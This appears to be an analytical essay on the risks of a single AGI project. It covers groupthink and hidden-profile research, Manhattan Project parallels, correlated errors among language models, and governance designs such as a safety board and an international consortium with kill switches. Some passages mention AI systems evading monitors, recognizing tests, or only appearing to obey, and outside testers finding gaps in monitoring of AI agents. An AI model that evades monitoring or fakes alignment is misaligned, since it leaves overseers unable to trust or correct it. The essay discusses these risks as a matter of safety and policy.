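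Janis described eight symptoms of groupthink. Members think the group is invulnerable and morally right. They explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They keep doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who dissents, while self-appointed "mindguards" protect the group from unwelcome information. The group then considers too few options, neglects the risks of the one it prefers and makes no backup plan.

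A project that met Yudkowsky's standard of operational adequacy would create several of these conditions on purpose. Closure would isolate it, one person would have technical control, and all the staff would share a view of how hard alignment is. But Janis's groups were overconfident, and Yudkowsky wanted people who expected the task to be terribly hard. That attitude should make a team more careful in general, but it would help less against an error in a method the whole team believed in.

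### What the tests found

Case studies are a poor test of groupthink theory, since researchers usually know a decision turned out badly before they look for groupthink in it. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) lists ten historical decisions that fit the pattern and five in which groups avoided it. The Cuban missile crisis is on both lists, because one researcher split it into a hasty decision to respond with force and a careful decision about what kind of force to use. Rose also cites a study by Roderick Kramer, who examined declassified documents on the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam and found signs of political calculation but not necessarily of groupthink.

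The most rigorous historical study in Esser's review compared ten cases. Its results matched Janis's judgment of which of his original groups had suffered from groupthink, but cohesion did little to explain why. Faults in how a group was organized and made decisions explained much more. Another reanalysis found that the best predictors were isolation, similarity among members and a leader who promoted one solution. These three conditions are more worrying for a closed project than cohesion would be.

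Esser also reviewed 11 laboratory studies. They gave little support to Janis's claim about cohesion, and in several of them close-knit groups censored themselves less than other groups. The results on leadership were more consistent, with groups whose leaders pushed their own view usually discussing fewer facts and considering fewer solutions. Ahlfinger and Esser's *Testing the groupthink model* later also found that such groups discussed fewer facts, and that they decided faster. There was also some evidence that poor procedures do harm. Only one of the experiments tested isolation. The isolated groups considered fewer alternatives and made worse decisions, but they also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often, which the theory does not predict.

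Cohesion may affect a group's decisions when the group feels threatened. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues gave some groups a shared label and told some that a video of them would be shown in training classes if they performed poorly. Groups with both the label and the threat made bad decisions, but so did groups with neither. In a later experiment, threatened groups made better decisions if they had an excuse ready for failure. An AGI project's leaders might have no such excuse if they had to admit that years of work had produced an unsafe system.

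In the most ambitious test of the whole theory, *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables*, Park (2000) videotaped 64 groups of four people and measured all 24 variables. Only two of 23 predictions held up. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, points out that seven of the other results were statistically significant in the opposite direction. At the usual threshold, chance would produce about one significant result in 23 tests, so it is hard to attribute those seven to chance. Park's 1990 review had found just 16 empirical studies and only partial support for the theory.

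Aldag also complains that people use the word "groupthink" in at least four ways. Some mean the complete theory, while others mean any group process that comes before a bad outcome, which makes groupthink lead to bad outcomes by definition. The psychologist Robert Baron, whom Rose quotes, concluded in 2005 that research had "largely failed to support the formulation's more ambitious and controversial predictions." Baron thought conformity and self-censorship were common in groups of all kinds, including groups that met few of Janis's conditions. If he is right, competing AI companies would suffer from them too, and groupthink alone is not a sufficient argument against a single project.

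### Evidence that nobody puts together

A separate line of research gives critics better evidence. In a "hidden profile" experiment, each member of a group has part of the evidence, and the best choice is clear only when they combine it. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two job candidates:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| All the evidence | 6 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 6 weaknesses |
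| What each judge knows | 2 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 2 weaknesses |

Candidate A is better, but B looks better to all three judges because they all know A's weaknesses and B's strengths, while each knows only two of A's strengths and two of B's weaknesses. Voting would not help. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes a similar case in which three people would each find a suspect guilty, although their combined evidence favors innocence.

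Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this method in 1985. Groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student body president, one of whom was better than the others. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the experimenters divided the information so that another candidate looked better at first, fewer than a quarter did. The students could have pooled what they knew, but they mostly talked about facts that everyone already had.

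In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies, covering more than 3,000 groups. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. If this is a ratio of odds, as is usual for such results, it would reduce a success rate of 80% to about 33%. They also found that groups mentioned far more shared than unshared information, by two standard deviations. Larger groups tend to talk for longer, but mostly about what everyone already knows.

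Sharing all the facts only partly solves the problem, because people tend to interpret new evidence in favor of their first choice. One set of experiments suggested that almost half of groups would still fail for this reason even if they exchanged all the relevant information. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) argue in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* that groups need to discuss and think about information more intensively and with less bias.

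Secret projects deliberately create hidden profiles by telling people only what they need to know. One team might see an AI behave oddly in tests while another knows of a training change that would explain it. The physicist Richard Feynman described a real case in his talk *Los Alamos from Below*. Army officers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, and thought the plant was safe because it would never hold that much. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes a much smaller amount dangerous. The Los Alamos physicist Emilio Segrè discovered the problem when he visited and saw workers moving tanks of uranium solution.

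But rival companies also keep evidence from each other. A merger could bring together test results that would otherwise stay in three separate laboratories, as long as the new project let its own staff discuss them. Robert Oppenheimer encouraged this kind of discussion at Los Alamos by holding regular meetings for scientists from different parts of the laboratory, although General Groves wanted to keep them apart. The hidden-profile results are therefore a better argument against secrecy within a project than against having only one project.

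### Real and appointed dissenters

A project could try to make up for its lack of variety by assigning someone to disagree. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that only talked. They also had more personal conflict, which might make a decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may shrink when misleading evidence is stronger.

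A person who really disagrees seems to be more useful than one who is openly playing devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared the two in experiments published in 2001. Genuine dissent led others to produce more and better ideas. Hearing a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more support for what they already believed, perhaps because they felt they had now considered the other side.

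A project that selects people partly for their agreement about alignment can appoint a critic for each meeting, but it may have turned away the applicants who would have criticized the plan without being told to.

### From students to laboratories

Most of the people in these experiments were students. According to Rose, a typical groupthink experiment puts three to six of them together for 20 to 40 minutes, and nothing important depends on their decision. Experts have months to decide. They write things down and can often run another test when they disagree. Aldag adds that established groups are often secure enough for members to challenge each other.

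Hidden-profile experiments are also artificial because the researcher arranges the evidence so that the information everyone shares points to the wrong answer. In ordinary life, shared information usually points to the same answer as the rest of the evidence. The eightfold difference therefore measures how badly groups handle an unusual situation, but it does not measure how often a laboratory would face one.

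Experts may also do worse than students in some respects. An employee of an AI company who disagrees might lose a career, friends and a lot of money, while a student risks only a moment of awkwardness. So the experiments can't be used to estimate how often a closed project would make mistakes, but they do suggest what to look for, mainly leaders who announce the answer early and evidence that stays within one team.

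### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

One of the closest historical parallels to a secret judgment about AGI comes from the Manhattan Project. In July 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theoretical physicists in Berkeley to study how a bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the bomb's heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing energy that would cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere burned.

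Oppenheimer traveled to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the research, that the bomb might ignite the air or the sea. Compton later wrote that they agreed never to make it unless the physicists reached a firm conclusion that this could not happen. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, another member of the Berkeley group, checked Teller's calculations and found unjustified assumptions. Robert Serber, also in the group, remembered the question being open for only a few hours.

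In their central calculation, the physicists compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose energy, because a nuclear fire can spread only if the heating is faster. Very hot air loses a great deal of energy as radiation. Nobody had good measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed that they fuse far more readily than seemed likely. According to the official history of Los Alamos, losses still exceeded gains by a factor of 60 at a temperature more than 100 times that of a fission bomb.

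Teller, Emil Konopinski and a colleague wrote the fullest surviving analysis, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, in August 1946, a year after the first bombs exploded. At temperatures higher than any bomb then under consideration could reach, the ratio of energy losses to gains fell to about 1.6, and a further effect would increase the losses. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called more work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The report remained secret until the 1970s.

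This closed group got the right answer, and in an encouraging way. Teller raised a frightening possibility, Oppenheimer took it to his superior, and a very able colleague tried to prove it wrong. The physicists made assumptions that exaggerated the danger, which left room for errors in their data. Bethe later insisted that ignition had been impossible, not just unlikely.

Still, everyone who checked the calculation worked on the project. Outsiders could not examine it before the first test, and they had no part in deciding how much certainty was enough. The physicists also had a well-tested theory of how hot matter loses energy. AGI developers have no comparable theory for calculating what goals a system will acquire in training. Kokotajlo expects arguments within an AGI project to have similarly high stakes but to involve fewer calculations and more speculation.

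Secret nuclear research did not always go well. In March 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific. They expected the test, called Castle Bravo, to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Outside physicists might have made the same mistake, but because of the secrecy they had no chance to catch it.

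### Checks inside a closed project

Supporters of a closed project can reply that it could check its leaders' judgment with an internal red team, a group whose job is to attack the organization's own systems and plans. Nemeth's results suggest that people will discount criticism from someone paid to criticize. But a red team that gets an AI to evade its monitors can demonstrate the failure instead of arguing for it. A red team's failure to find problems is harder to interpret, because the system may be safe, the team may have had too little time, or the AI may have recognized the test.

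Janis recommended bringing in outside experts, having separate groups work on the same question, and holding a "second chance" meeting before a decision becomes final. These ideas are sensible, but Rose found very little research on whether they work. Some evidence supports making people answer for their decisions. In an experiment that Esser describes, groups whose members would have to account for their choice found it harder to agree, shared influence more equally and took fewer risks. A follow-up found similar effects among men but not among women. An AGI project might therefore decide more carefully if its leaders had to justify themselves to someone outside it, even someone who was not an expert on AI.

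Outside reviewers with security clearances could see the secret evidence without having helped to create it. The US government had such reviewers after World War II. In October 1949, a committee of leading scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer, that advised the Atomic Energy Commission opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead anyway in January 1950. Secrecy had not prevented frank disagreement among experts, but the public could not read the committee's report or judge whether Truman had a good answer to it.

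Outside review can also find technical problems that insiders have missed. In October 2026, METR reported that outside testers had found gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI had given the testers deep access, but a closed project could refuse that access or choose reviewers who shared its views.

### Rivals who think alike

The other reply is that competition provides less independent judgment than it seems to. Leading AI companies hire from each other, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Many researchers at these companies have read the same papers and hold similar beliefs about what AI will do. The companies also use broadly similar technical methods and have the same financial reasons to decide that a system is ready to sell.

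Shared blind spots could remove most of the benefit of a second review. Suppose a review team misses 30% of serious flaws. If a second team is equally good and its mistakes are independent, only 9% of flaws will get past both. Now suppose 20% of flaws are invisible to anyone with the usual training, and each team independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each team still misses 30%, but about 21% of flaws now get past both.

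The example also assumes that the second team can examine the system. Rival companies cannot inspect each other's unreleased systems, so three companies may amount to three closed groups making similar judgments about different systems.

How a single project came about would affect how much disagreement it contained. A company that became dominant would probably keep its existing habits and leaders. A merger would bring together people who had made different choices, at least until a common management decided whose approach to follow. A national project could recruit from universities as well as companies, but security clearances would exclude many foreign researchers, who make up a large part of the field. An international project would have the widest choice of reviewers, including some who answered to governments with no interest in protecting its reputation, but it would also have the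 most people who could leak its secrets.

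## What is lost when there is only one approach to building AGI?

A project whose staff argued freely could still put all its effort into one technical approach, and a hidden flaw in that approach would affect everything the project built. This is the monoculture objection, named after the practice of planting the same crop in every field, which can let one disease destroy the whole harvest.

"Monoculture" can mean three things here. In a research monoculture, everyone tries to build and align AGI by the same method. In a deployment monoculture, everyone depends on the same finished system. In a value monoculture, all the AI that people use has the same values built in.

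A project can have one kind of diversity without the others. It might fund four research methods but release only one model. It might let customers adapt that model to many moral and political outlooks, but every version could still contain a flaw from the original. Competing companies can sell separate systems built in much the same way.

Deployment monocultures already exist in ordinary software. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike had competitors, but so many organizations used its software that one mistake hit them all at once. But an advantage of relying on one system is that engineers who find a flaw have only one system to fix.

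### When the best attempt decides and when the worst does

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished two kinds of shared problem. In a "best-shot" problem, the best individual effort decides the result for everyone, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and only one has to find it. In a "weakest-link" problem, the worst effort does, as when each farmer on an island maintains part of a seawall and the sea comes in over the lowest part.

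Suppose four teams try different approaches to alignment, each with a 30% chance of working. If the outcomes are independent, all four fail with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the chance that at least one works is 76%, compared with 30% for a single team.

Now suppose that four projects each launch an AGI, and each has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is 0.9⁴, or 66%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 34%, compared with 10% for a single project.

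Real projects are not independent. We can model this simply by supposing that, with probability r, all four have the same outcome, and that otherwise their outcomes are independent. The correlation between any two projects is then r.

| Correlation | At least one of four approaches works (30% each) | At least one of four projects causes a catastrophe (10% each) | All four systems fail (10% each) |
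|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 34% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 39% | 15% | 8% |
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 10% |

Correlation between the four projects' failures removes much of the benefit of having four research approaches, but also much of the danger of having four launches. If we could not recover from even one catastrophe, four similar projects would be safer than four varied ones with the same individual risks, because the similar projects are more likely to fail together or not at all.

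Whether alignment is a best-shot or a weakest-link problem depends on what happens after the first success or failure. Finding an alignment method is a best-shot problem if the team that finds one shares it and other developers adopt it before they build anything dangerous. Launching AGI is a weakest-link problem if one misaligned system can do irreparable harm and nobody can stop it. Yudkowsky feared this would happen if a careless project had a powerful system while a careful one was still working on safety.

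If other AI systems could contain a misaligned one, a catastrophe would happen only if all of them failed, as in the last column, so variety would be very valuable. But the first AGI might instead determine the outcome on its own, either by causing a catastrophe or by letting its owners stop all other projects. The danger would then be the risk from that first project, and the number of projects would matter only if a race made its developers hastier.

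Supporters and critics of a single project may therefore both be right, but about different stages. It would be better to have many independent teams look for alignment methods and then allow very few AGI launches than to rely on one team for both stages or allow many launches.

Hirshleifer also predicted that people tend to leave the work to someone else when only the best effort counts, but do this much less when the worst effort decides the outcome. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed both predictions in experiments. Competing AI companies might therefore spend too little on unusual alignment research, since each can hope to use a rival's discovery, while a single project has nobody to leave the work to.

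### The most optimistic developer decides

Even a well-meaning and careful developer can launch a harmful system. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what happens when any one of several well-meaning people can go ahead alone. Each person acts if they estimate that the action would do more good than harm. Because the estimates contain random errors, the most optimistic person decides for everyone. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-19th century, and one landowner, Thomas Austin, did so, thinking a few would do little harm.

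If each person has a probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of n people goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In the main example, the true value of the action is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so p is about 16%. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is then about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

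This is a good argument for limiting who can launch an AGI, but it does not show that one project should decide alone. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a rule that lets only the tallest person in the group decide. The rule removes the bias toward action but gives no protection against that person's errors. In the five-person example, a single decision-maker would go wrong 16% of the time and a majority vote only 3%, because the vote uses all five judgments. Several projects, or several independent reviewers of one project, could hold such a vote.

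Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem. If an action has a true value of +1 and any of five members can veto it, there is a 58% chance that at least one will. An international project that needed every member government's consent might fail to release a very useful system, or even to make an urgent repair.

The calculation also assumes that people never ask why nobody else has acted. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers people who do. Their decision matters only if everyone else has held back, which suggests that the others saw a problem. In one of the post's examples, 15 people each have an impression that is right 75% of the time. If they all followed their impressions, somebody would go ahead with a harmful action 99% of the time. Rational people with a favorable impression would act only about 15% of the time, which cuts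 the chance of a mistake to about 43%. A majority vote would cut that chance to less than 2%.

Bostrom and colleagues advise people in this position to be less willing to act alone. But *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that they concede history does not clearly support this advice.

### How different are rival companies?

Competition does not guarantee variety and may even reduce it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyzes two firms that each want to hire one person and that hire in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm ranked the candidates itself, it would have an independent judgment of who was best, which can be worth more than the algorithm's extra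 accuracy.

Kleinberg and Raghavan consider two firms that can use the same algorithm to decide whom to hire. They prove that for some algorithms, under fairly general conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it. AI companies may face a similar problem, because each has a reason to adopt whichever training method currently works best, even though the industry might learn more if they tried different ones.

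The comparison with hiring is loose, because two companies can use the same training method, while only one firm can hire the best candidate. Even in hiring, the harm may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that a hiring market of this general kind could lose from monoculture, and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave.

Researchers have compared models' mistakes to try to measure how much the models differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. In a larger set of 349 models, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from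 the same company shared more errors, but accurate models from different companies also shared many. Some of this overlap is natural, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the rest.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have gotten no interview. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuited to the job.

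Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by having them judge which of two responses was better. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The cost of shared errors can be expressed with the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. By this measure, the three judges provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Across the six leading models in the study, those from different companies shared errors about as much as three Google models did with each other.

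Adding five weaker open-weight models to those six raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of a majority vote from 90% to 91.5%. But the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were more accurate on their own, at 93.3%, so the most independent group was not the most accurate.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the correlation. Suppose 4% of the official answers were wrong, and each judge independently made mistakes on 4% of questions. The judges would appear about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random errors to the answer key barely changed their result for weaker models, but such errors matter more for judges that are nearly always right.

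*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares using one small model repeatedly with using several different ones to make rough numerical estimates. Repeated estimates from one model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 of them would provide about as much information as 1.1 independent estimates. Estimates from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 would provide about as much as 1.65. Using different models helped, but much less than one might expect from 30 separate sources. An audit suggested that mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause of the shared errors.

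Other results vary widely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two perfect forecasters who both gave an event a 30% chance would have the same error whatever happened. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 within one group of models, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. That comparison used 62 tasks, so the true correlation could be as high as about 0.36.

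Today's companies therefore seem to provide some variety, but less than their number suggests. If four approaches to alignment were as closely correlated as the three leading judges, the chance that at least one worked would be about 50%, not 76%. However, none of these studies measured how correlated alignment approaches are. Two models could make the same mistakes on a test but behave very differently when they had an opportunity to deceive people.

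### One set of values

Flaws in an AI's values are harder to find than wrong answers, because questions like how much freedom people should give up for safety have no agreed answers to check against. The people who chose a project's values would probably see nothing wrong with them. If everyone also relied on the same AI for advice, fewer people might come across a different view. Forethought argues that concentrated power would probably make humanity less likely to reflect collectively and explore many kinds of future.

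It is not clear how readily people absorb an AI's outlook. Spiro compared forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The forecasts moved toward AI models' predictions, but this could be because forecasters normally become more accurate over time. The study was too small to rule out a modest influence. Its forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had less reason than most people to defer to the models.

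Competing companies offer only limited protection from a value monoculture. They write different rules for their models but train them on much of the same text and sell them to many of the same customers. A national project might also face political pressure to adopt the government's values. An international project could draw on more traditions, though its members might settle for the few values they all accept.

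### Could one project keep several approaches alive?

Supporters of a single project have a good reply to the objection that it would create a research monoculture. One organization can pay several teams to try different methods, let them share what they learn, and still launch only one AGI. The Manhattan Project did something similar.

In May 1942, the scientists directing the American bomb program were considering four ways to make bomb material. Three separated the rare uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, and the fourth used a reactor to make plutonium. According to a US Department of Energy history (2010), the scientists had no clear favorite, so they recommended pursuing all four. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, quotes James Conant's warning that dropping some of the methods might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously."

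Los Alamos also worked on two main bomb designs. The gun design fired one piece of bomb material into another. Implosion, which used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium, was much harder and began as a backup. In 1944, tests showed that plutonium from a reactor at Oak Ridge split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples, so a plutonium gun would have fizzled. Oppenheimer switched most of the laboratory's work to implosion, which worked.

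Meanwhile, no single method of enriching uranium was producing enough. The project's leaders stopped treating the methods as competitors and connected them, so that slightly enriched uranium from one plant fed the next. Separate companies that kept their methods secret from each other might have found this very difficult.

In 1942, however, the program's executive committee considered putting all its money into a single method, electromagnetic separation, until Conant dissuaded it. Thermal diffusion, another method the project eventually used, was developed outside it. Conant and Vannevar Bush had concluded in 1942 that thermal diffusion would take too long to make a major contribution, but the physicist Philip Abelson kept developing it for the US Navy, which Roosevelt had excluded from the bomb program. Bush later encouraged the Navy to give Abelson more support. In 1944 Oppenheimer told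 Groves about Abelson's work, and Groves ordered a plant more than 20 times as large as Abelson's. If Groves had controlled all uranium research, there might have been no such work for him to use.

The project canceled another method, the centrifuge, in November 1942 because parts kept failing. This was sensible in wartime, but engineers in the Soviet Union made the centrifuge practical after the war, and it is now the standard way to enrich uranium.

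The other methods kept going partly because they belonged to different laboratories, which competed keenly for support, and partly because the project had plenty of money. Lenfle considers wartime urgency the main reason for the strategy. He thinks that with more time, the project's leaders would probably have done more basic research before starting development.

A single AGI project with no serious rival would be under less time pressure, so it could try its approaches one after another. Four attempts in a row give the same 76% chance of success as four at once, provided people notice each failure and survive it. But managers without a deadline might also see parallel teams as waste. In the 1950s, economists at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, criticized the Air Force for centralizing its research too much. Lenfle recounts their argument that parallel efforts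 were worth paying for when nobody knew which design would work, though the benefit of adding more fell quickly beyond three or four.

Pursuing several approaches to AGI in parallel could be very expensive. Under Greenblatt's formula for research speed, four teams that split the staff and computing power equally would each work at a quarter of the project's full speed. The project could save money by testing its approaches on small models and dropping the weaker ones, but only if the problems of large models also appeared in small ones.

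A single project that tried several approaches would also have to recognize which one worked. The Manhattan Project's managers could measure how much uranium each plant produced, but a failed alignment method might produce an AI that only appeared to obey. Suppose every sound approach passes the project's tests, but so do half of the unsound ones, and the project chooses at random among those that pass. With four independent approaches that each have a 30% chance of being sound, it would choose a sound one only about 45% of the time. Competing companies would have the same difficulty with their own tests.

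A merger would begin with several approaches, while a dominant company would probably keep the one that had made it dominant. The project's managers would determine whether the variety lasted. Forethought notes that teams inside one project might still race each other, which could bring back some of the pressure that the project was meant to remove. A new director could also end the competition by canceling the least popular approach.

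Governments have sometimes kept internal competition going for a long time. In 1952 the United States set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory, in Livermore, California, partly to compete with Los Alamos. Both still exist and review each other's work, decades after the collapse of the Soviet Union. But each has its own staff, managers and supporters in Congress. An AGI project that gave its teams this much independence would be more likely to keep pursuing several approaches, but it would give up some of the central control that many supporters of such a project want.

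## Can a single project be designed so that its power stays limited?

Designs for a single AGI project usually include a board, a charter and a list of things the project may not do. In their analysis for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop such a project from "ignoring the checks and balances once it has huge amounts of power." They had not seen a convincing plan for preventing this. But they think the design matters a great deal, because good and bad versions of a single project differ more from each other than one project differs from several.

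Anyone who proposes a way to limit the project's power has to say who could tell that the project had broken a rule and still be able to respond. A limit might work in the early years but fail once the project's AI can replace the people, money or machines that outsiders controlled.

### A project that may only train and test

Hadshar and Davidson themselves suggest giving the project a narrow role. It would carry out pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and test the resulting models for safety. It would have to let several private companies use models nearly as good as its best, which they would adapt to particular purposes and compete to sell. Lawmakers could also ban the project from buying advertisements, investing in media companies or lobbying, and restrict its right to make money.

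This would separate building the most advanced AI from selling it. The project could not charge monopoly prices to the public, and customers who distrusted one company's version could buy another's. Also, no other Western organization would be racing to train a bigger model.

A regulator would have to enforce the restrictions. The companies could help, since they would lose money if the project held back its best work. But they would see only the models they received, and a company that complained might fear losing access to the only supplier.

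The most serious gap in the restrictions is the testing they allow. To learn whether a model can automate AI research, testers have to train it for that work and give it the tools. The project would then lawfully possess the kind of AI that could cause an intelligence explosion. If its staff used that AI to design their next model, they could argue that they were still only training and testing. The project might therefore become far more capable than everyone else, even if the restrictions kept it out of the chatbot business.

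Forethought has another proposal that would help with this, although Hadshar and Davidson meant it for a world with several developers. The leading developer would have to sell the others the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. A single project could instead sell the weights to its partner companies, which could search the models for secret loyalties.

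The advantage of a limit on computing power is that the gap in compute would stay tenfold however fast the project moved, whereas a fixed delay would leave the companies further behind as research sped up. But the project would know better than any regulator how good its latest algorithms were, so it could understate the power of its best model. Each company that held the weights would also be another target for spies.

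### A board that can refuse

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes a more conventional design for a US government project. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the legal power to stop the project. Staff would have to present a safety case before and after pre-training a model, before using it internally, and before giving it more permissions. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

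Any worried employee could trigger a short halt, and longer halts would need approval from more senior people. An employee who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous while a representative argued the case. A special inspector general could audit the project, and a separate team could estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage.

These are sensible protections against an accident, but they offer less protection against a power grab. An AI that faithfully helped a president stay in office after losing an election might pass every safety test. The paper treats power grabs as outside its scope and proposes limiting the board to technical safety as far as possible, partly to keep the board itself from becoming too powerful.

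The paper models the selection of the AGI board's members on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Department of Energy must respond to the safety board's recommendations but can reject them. The AGI board's decisions would be binding, more like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

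Limiting the project's power would be difficult because the president would both run it and choose the people who supervised it. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later found this unlawful but did not order him to reinstate those who had sued. In June 2025, he fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress could respond to similar dismissals at an AGI project by cutting off its funding, but only if enough members were willing and the project still needed the money.

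### Sharing control among countries

William MacAskill's plan for an international project, "Intelsat for AGI," would give other governments part of the control. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a compromise in which allies would have real influence over a few important decisions and the United States would make the rest. This should make the plan more acceptable to Washington and less bureaucratic.

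Forethought's detailed version has nine founding members: the United States, its seven partners in MacAskill and Hadshar's coalition of democracies, and New Zealand. The United States holds 52% of the shares, and the other eight together hold 15%. Another 10% is for countries that follow the rules, including countries outside the project, and the remaining 23% is for sale to new members, including companies. Votes are proportional to shares, except that companies get no votes.

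The shares would stay fixed because AGI might let a country increase its population very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens. Forethought fears that under one person, one vote, the fastest-growing country could then take over. If each country had one vote instead, each person in a tiny country would have far more influence than each American.

A simple majority would settle ordinary questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include which company builds the AGI, what limits apply to its values, when to deploy a model, and whether to release its weights. According to the plan's summary, two-thirds of the founding members must also agree, so the United States would need support from at least five of its eight partners.

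The draft treaty leaves out this second requirement, which could leave the allies without any power. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%. It could then make every major decision alone, and even amend the treaty. The same thing might happen at the start, before the project had sold those shares. The drafters could easily fix this detail of the voting rules.

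MacAskill's proposal combines voting with physical and technical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centers. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt its model weights and give each founding member part of the key, so that two-thirds of the founding members would have to cooperate to unlock them.

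Of these designs, this one best answers Hadshar and Davidson's question, because it would work even against an American government that no longer wanted to obey. But soldiers who seized a data center might get a working copy of a model, because a computer has to decrypt the model's weights to run it, unless special hardware can keep them hidden. They might also disconnect the kill switch. Even without the existing weights, the United States could train another model, because it would have half the computers and many of the engineers. The switches would be most useful against a government that had only begun to break away.

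Countries outside the project could buy AI services, receive a share of the profits, and get a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. In return, they would agree not to attack members or, without permission, train models with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. But the members would decide whether to enforce the sovereignty promise, and an outsider would have little recourse if they broke it.

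Members would have to replace this interim arrangement with permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. MacAskill expects people to design a better system once they have had more time to think and can ask advanced AI for help. That is reasonable if the members still have similar bargaining power by then, but if an intelligence explosion takes a year, the allies may be negotiating with a government that no longer needs them.

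### MAGIC and the "CERN for AI"

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a stricter monopoly. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to do advanced AI research, and its members would ban everyone else from training runs above a compute limit, initially 10²⁴ operations. Governments would require cloud companies to block runs above the limit. All countries could join, and MAGIC would share the benefits among its members.

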